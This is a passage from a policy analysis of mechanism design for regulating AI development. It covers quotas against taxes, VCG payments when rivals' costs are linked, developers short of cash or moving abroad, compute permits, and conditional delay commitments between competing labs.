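Koh and Sanguanmoo base their whole analysis on irreversible development. Their developer learns privately about a technology's dangers while developing it, and the regulator does not know how, or how fast, the developer will learn. They emphasise the danger that the developer slowly grows more confident while nothing goes wrong. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its system is safe, and that an unsafe system would have a 10% chance each month of causing a visible accident. After a year without an accident, the developer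 is 97% sure and carries on. A regulator that cares more than the developer about the remaining 3% would have stopped development, especially if the system has grown more powerful in the meantime.

A charge per unit of development does not reliably prevent this. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, in the worst case, such a tax can leave the regulator with unlimited losses. The best protection against the worst case is to charge a fixed fee for taking part, allow development up to a hard quota at no further charge, and ban any development beyond it. The regulator may adjust the quota as it learns, but only in response to its own knowledge. The quota remains the best worst-case choice when the regulator is unsure of the developer's payoffs.

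That is nearly the opposite of setting a cap from developers' reports. But Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best when the developer learns in the way that is worst for the regulator, and they study a single developer, so there is no trading between firms. A regulator that thought ordinary cases more likely would have more use for cost reports. Their result still weighs against a price ceiling with unlimited extra permits, because it removes the hard limit when developers are most confident.

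### When a rival's decisions change the cost

All the truthful schemes described so far assume that a developer's permit demand curve doesn't depend on other developers' delays. In a race between developers, though, the cost of a delay depends on who else is delayed. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in the summer of 2026, so each probably lost fewer customers to the other than if it had held back alone.

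This can make the total misleading even when every developer bids honestly. Suppose that bids still add up to 100 − x, but half of what a developer loses by giving up a permit goes to its rivals as new business. The loss to developers as a group is then only half the bid total. The best cap is about 33 permits, where (100 − x)/2 = x. If the regulator takes the bids at face value, it issues 50, and society is about $208 million worse off than under the best cap.

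The VCG principle can handle this problem if developers may submit more detailed reports. Each developer would state its costs for every way of dividing the permits, rather than how many permits it wants at each price. It would then pay for its effect on rivals' sales as well as on their permits. Honesty would again be a dominant strategy, but the reports would be very long. If the regulator chose between three lengths of delay for each of five developers, each developer would have to price 243 combinations, most of which it has never thought about.

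More detailed reports do not help when a developer's cost depends on something that only its rival knows. Suppose developer 2 alone knows whether its next model is nearly ready. The regulator is considering whether to make developer 1 delay a release. The delay would prevent $100 million of harm. The table shows what it would do in each case, in millions of dollars.

| Developer 2's model | Harm prevented | Developer 1's loss | Developer 2's gain | Net benefit of the delay |
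|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly ready | 100 | 200 | 80 | −20 |
| Far from ready | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

If developer 2's model is nearly ready, the regulator should not order the delay. But developer 2 wants the delay, so it says its model is far from ready. The regulator calculates that a delay would bring a net benefit of $60 million and orders one, and developer 2 gains $80 million.

A VCG payment is supposed to prevent such a lie by charging developer 2 for the harm to everyone else. Developer 1 loses $200 million and the lie prevents $100 million of damage, so the actual harm is $100 million, and charging that much would make the lie unprofitable. But the regulator has to estimate developer 1's loss from what developer 2 reported. That loss then appears to be only $40 million, which is less than the damage prevented, so the regulator charges developer 2 nothing. If costs were independent,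 developer 1 would have reported its own loss, but here it can't because it doesn't know how close its rival is.

*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) shows that when each participant knows several separate things that affect the others' payoffs, usually no payment rule can both make honesty worthwhile and lead to the best outcome. Such a rule can exist if each participant's private information can be reduced to a single number that affects its own payoff more strongly than anyone else's. An AI developer, however, knows how close its next model is, how capable it will be and what its safeguards cost, and each of these would matter to a rival in a different way.

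The theorem rules out a perfect scheme, but a regulator could still get fairly close to the best cap if rivals' private information has only a small effect on each developer's costs. The size of this effect would depend on how quickly customers switch between models, which outsiders could study without asking the developers.

### Developers that cannot pay or can leave

The theory also assumes that developers can pay what they owe. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a developer whose tax in any period cannot exceed its revenue in that period. If its product earns $60 million and has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, the regulator expects $100 million of harm, but the developer expects to pay only $3 million. Liability then fails even if the regulator and developer agree about the risk. Charging the tax in advance leads the developer to make the right decision about a full release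 but to run tests that are too large. The limit on test size still works because it doesn't depend on taking money from the developer.

An advantage of permits is that developers pay before they cause any risk. But a developer short of cash will bid less than permits are worth to it. If developer 2 can spend no more than $600 million at the auction in the two-developer example, the price settles at about $43 million and it gets 14 permits instead of 25. Another permit would be worth $72 million to it, but it has no money left. The regulator issues 43 permits instead of 50 and may conclude from the low bid that safety is cheap for developer 2, when the bid is low only because it lacks cash. Small developers are the most likely to have this problem, while large ones may be able to borrow.

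A developer can also escape the scheme by moving abroad. Under Montero's auction, each of the two developers has a total cost of $1,667 million. If moving to a country without permits would cost developer 1 only $1,000 million, it leaves and causes 50 risk units there. If the harm crosses borders, as a cyberattack would, a regulator that accounts for the foreign risk then issues only 17 permits to developer 2. Total risk is 67 units, and developer 2's cost rises to $2,083 million, which gives it more reason to leave.

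Refunds of the kind Montero describes would reduce developer 1's cost to about $1,111 million, but it would still leave. Free permits would cost developers less, but would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. The cost of moving is also hard to verify. A developer that would have to spend $3 billion to move can claim that it would cost $1 billion, and the regulator has to decide whether to believe it. The regulator could weaken the threat of moving by requiring permits for any model sold in its country, wherever the developer is based, but this would not cover a model that a foreign developer only tests or uses internally.

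### Simpler permits, wider coverage and conditional promises

One response to the measurement problem is to issue permits for compute alone. The regulator could then meter compute instead of rating each developer's safeguards, so developers would have no rating to game. But honest bids would reveal how much developers value compute, not what safety costs them. A developer that made its models safer would need as many permits as before. To set the cap, the regulator would also still have to estimate how much risk a unit of compute carries. If it assumed one risk unit each, and better methods then raised this to one and a half, a cap meant to allow 50 risk units would allow 75.

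Christoph describes compute permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses. On this view, permits would limit the overall scale of development and other rules would deal with safeguards. That division is reasonable, but the regulator would have to learn about the cost of safeguards another way.

International coverage would help with relocation and races, since developers could not avoid the cap by moving and would lose fewer customers to rivals outside it. Guerreiro and colleagues call cooperation essential when AI causes harm across borders, although their model covers a single country. Christoph suggests that coalitions of countries recognise one another's audits, which would save developers from repeating them. Mutual recognition would also let developers look for the country with the most lenient auditors, much as plants in Gujarat could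 look for the most lenient audit firm. Random repeat checks by another country's inspectors would be a safeguard, if governments let them in.

Conditional commitments address the race more directly. Suppose each of two developers would lose $200 million by delaying a release alone but only $20 million if both delayed, and each delay would prevent $100 million of harm. If the regulator asks about delaying alone, an honest developer reports $200 million, and the regulator decides that the delay is not worth it. The developer would report only $20 million if asked about a delay that its rival also made. The regulator should therefore ask about a joint delay whenever its rules will bind both developers. A developer could also promise in advance to delay if the other does.

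A conditional promise is useful only if the developers and the regulator can check whether the condition has been met, so it depends on the same audits as the rest of the scheme. A developer that wants to look responsible can also make its promise conditional on a rival it knows will refuse, and then carry on as before. The regulator could guard against this by choosing the rivals itself, and only from those already subject to its cap.
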